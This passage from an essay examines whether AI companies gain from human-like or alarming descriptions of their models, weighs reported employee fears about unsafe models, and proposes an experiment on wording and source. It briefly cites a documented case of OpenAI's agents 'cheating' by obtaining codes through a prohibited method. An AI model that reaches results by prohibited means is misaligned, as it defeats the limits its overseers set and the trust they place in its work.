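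The second alleged benefit is avoiding blame. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji call human terms a "convenient rhetorical tactic" for companies that want to distance themselves from harm, including the deaths of some users. Brookings adds that such terms can reduce scrutiny of where companies get their data and how they make money. But Petersen and Almor's experiment does not reliably show that agent wording lowers the blame people assign to a company. Companies can also escape blame without human terms. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that coverage in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals, which leaves no particular company responsible for fixing them.

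A company that advertises the dangers of its AI may make itself easier to blame. Carro and Lagnado's participants heavily blamed a developer that had ignored a warning from its own tests. A company that publishes alarming test results and then releases the model anyway is in a similar position, and can hardly argue afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Talk of superhuman AI may affect regulation as well. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji argue that it shifts attention from bias and inaccuracy to dangers that may never arise. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not have this effect on ordinary readers, though lawmakers with limited time might respond differently. A large company could also welcome expensive safety rules if smaller competitors could not afford to follow them.

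But using fear to influence regulation is risky, because people who believe that a system could threaten humanity may ask the government to stop a company from training the next one. That would harm the company's business much more than a rule on biased hiring software would. The Quinnipiac poll found broad support for independent safety standards, even if they slowed development.

These benefits conflict. A company that wants customers needs them to believe that it controls a powerful system, but that belief undermines any claim that it isn't to blame because it could not have controlled the system. A warning that frightens lawmakers enough to distract them from present harms may also lead them to restrict the company.

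Critics can answer that companies say different things to different audiences. A company might tell investors that its AI is powerful, a court that it is unpredictable, and lawmakers that the company is acting responsibly. LaCroix and colleagues accuse people in AI of a similar move, switching between the human and technical meanings of a word. With this answer, critics can still claim that companies benefit, but it weakens the claim that companies systematically shape the public's picture of AI, because the public hears all the messages, including the contradictory ones.

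It also makes the claim about benefits harder to test. If critics treat warnings as marketing and reassurances as covering up harm, nothing a company could publish would count against their claim. They need to name in advance a message that would not serve the company, such as a warning that loses it a sale, delays a product or supports a law that would restrict it more than its competitors.

### Private fears and commercial interests

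The best defence of the companies is that many of their own employees seem to think the danger is real. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought it would be safe to release their companies' strongest internal models. Some believed the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training. Employees would have little reason to worry among themselves about a danger they had invented to impress customers.

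Coxon's resignation also suggests that the warning was sincere, since people rarely quit a job to promote their employer's product. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI and still considers the risk of extinction significant. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

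Axios did not report what share of employees held these fears, and those who talked to a reporter were no longer speaking only in private. People who already expect AI to be extremely powerful may be more likely to join an AI company, so their agreement is weaker evidence of real danger than it would be if they had started out sceptical. Still, the report makes it hard to argue that the warnings are only marketing.

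The industry's messages about AI also vary more than they presumably would in a coordinated campaign. Ball divides the industry's members into "boosters" and "doomers", though he thinks the difference between them is less clear than it looks. UW News notes that talk of AI killing everyone has been common at Anthropic for years. In the dispute over Dwarkesh Patel's "civilizations", an OpenAI researcher defended picturing agents as people but warned that the agents' psychology differs from ours.

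Companies may still gain from the warnings. A surgeon can sincerely recommend an operation and earn money from it, and patients still have good reason to want a second opinion. Similarly, an AI researcher can sincerely fear a model and own shares that rise in value because the model is thought to be powerful. Ball's argument allows for this because it depends on who has the authority to define the danger, not on whether they believe what they say.

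Evidence of motive would have to come from elsewhere, such as internal messages in which executives chose a frightening description because it would help sales, or dropped an accurate one because it wouldn't. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji cite no such evidence. They quote Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, who described chatbots as "designed to trick you" into thinking that someone is there. His remark is about how companies build chatbots and doesn't show why they describe failures as they do.

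Chirag Shah, another researcher UW News interviewed, partly agrees with critics who say that large AI companies create scares to distract people from real problems. Shah also agrees with Hinton that the security threats are real and thinks the two views are compatible. That seems right, because a company can exploit a danger that exists. The public needs to know about the danger no matter who profits from the warning.

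### A test of wording and source

An experiment could show whether company messages change people's threat models if it separated the company's words from the facts of the incident and from the company's authority. Researchers could recruit people for a weekly AI newsletter that runs for six months. Each issue would describe a real failure that both a company and outside investigators had documented, as OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face attack. The researchers would randomly assign each person one of four versions:

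| | Human terms | Plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Credited to the company** | "OpenAI reports that its agents cheated" | "OpenAI reports that its agents obtained the codes by a prohibited method" |
| **Credited to outside investigators** | "Investigators report that OpenAI's agents cheated" | "Investigators report that OpenAI's agents obtained the codes by a prohibited method" |

All four versions would contain the same facts, including what the company had failed to do. Both the company and the investigators had documented those facts, so the researchers would not have to deceive anyone about the source.

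The main question should be open-ended: "Describe the most likely way that AI could cause serious harm in the next ten years. What would happen, and who would be at fault?" Participants would answer before the first issue, after the last one, and three months later. Raters who did not know which version a participant had received would record whether the answer described an AI acting by itself, a person misusing AI, or a careless company.

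If a third of people would normally describe an AI acting by itself, a study would need about 2,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point rise in that share, or about 4,100 if 30% dropped out. Testing whether human terms have more effect when they come from a company would take about four times as many people.

If human terms changed participants' answers and the change was still there three months later, the critics would have the evidence they lack. If only the source mattered, Ball would be right about the industry's authority, but replacing "cheated" with a plainer phrase would do little to reduce that authority. If neither mattered, six months of company messages would have added little to what people already believed from films, campaigns and other news. Participants would still see these during the experiment, so it could measure only the effect of additional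 messages, not the effect of everything companies have told the public since ChatGPT's release.
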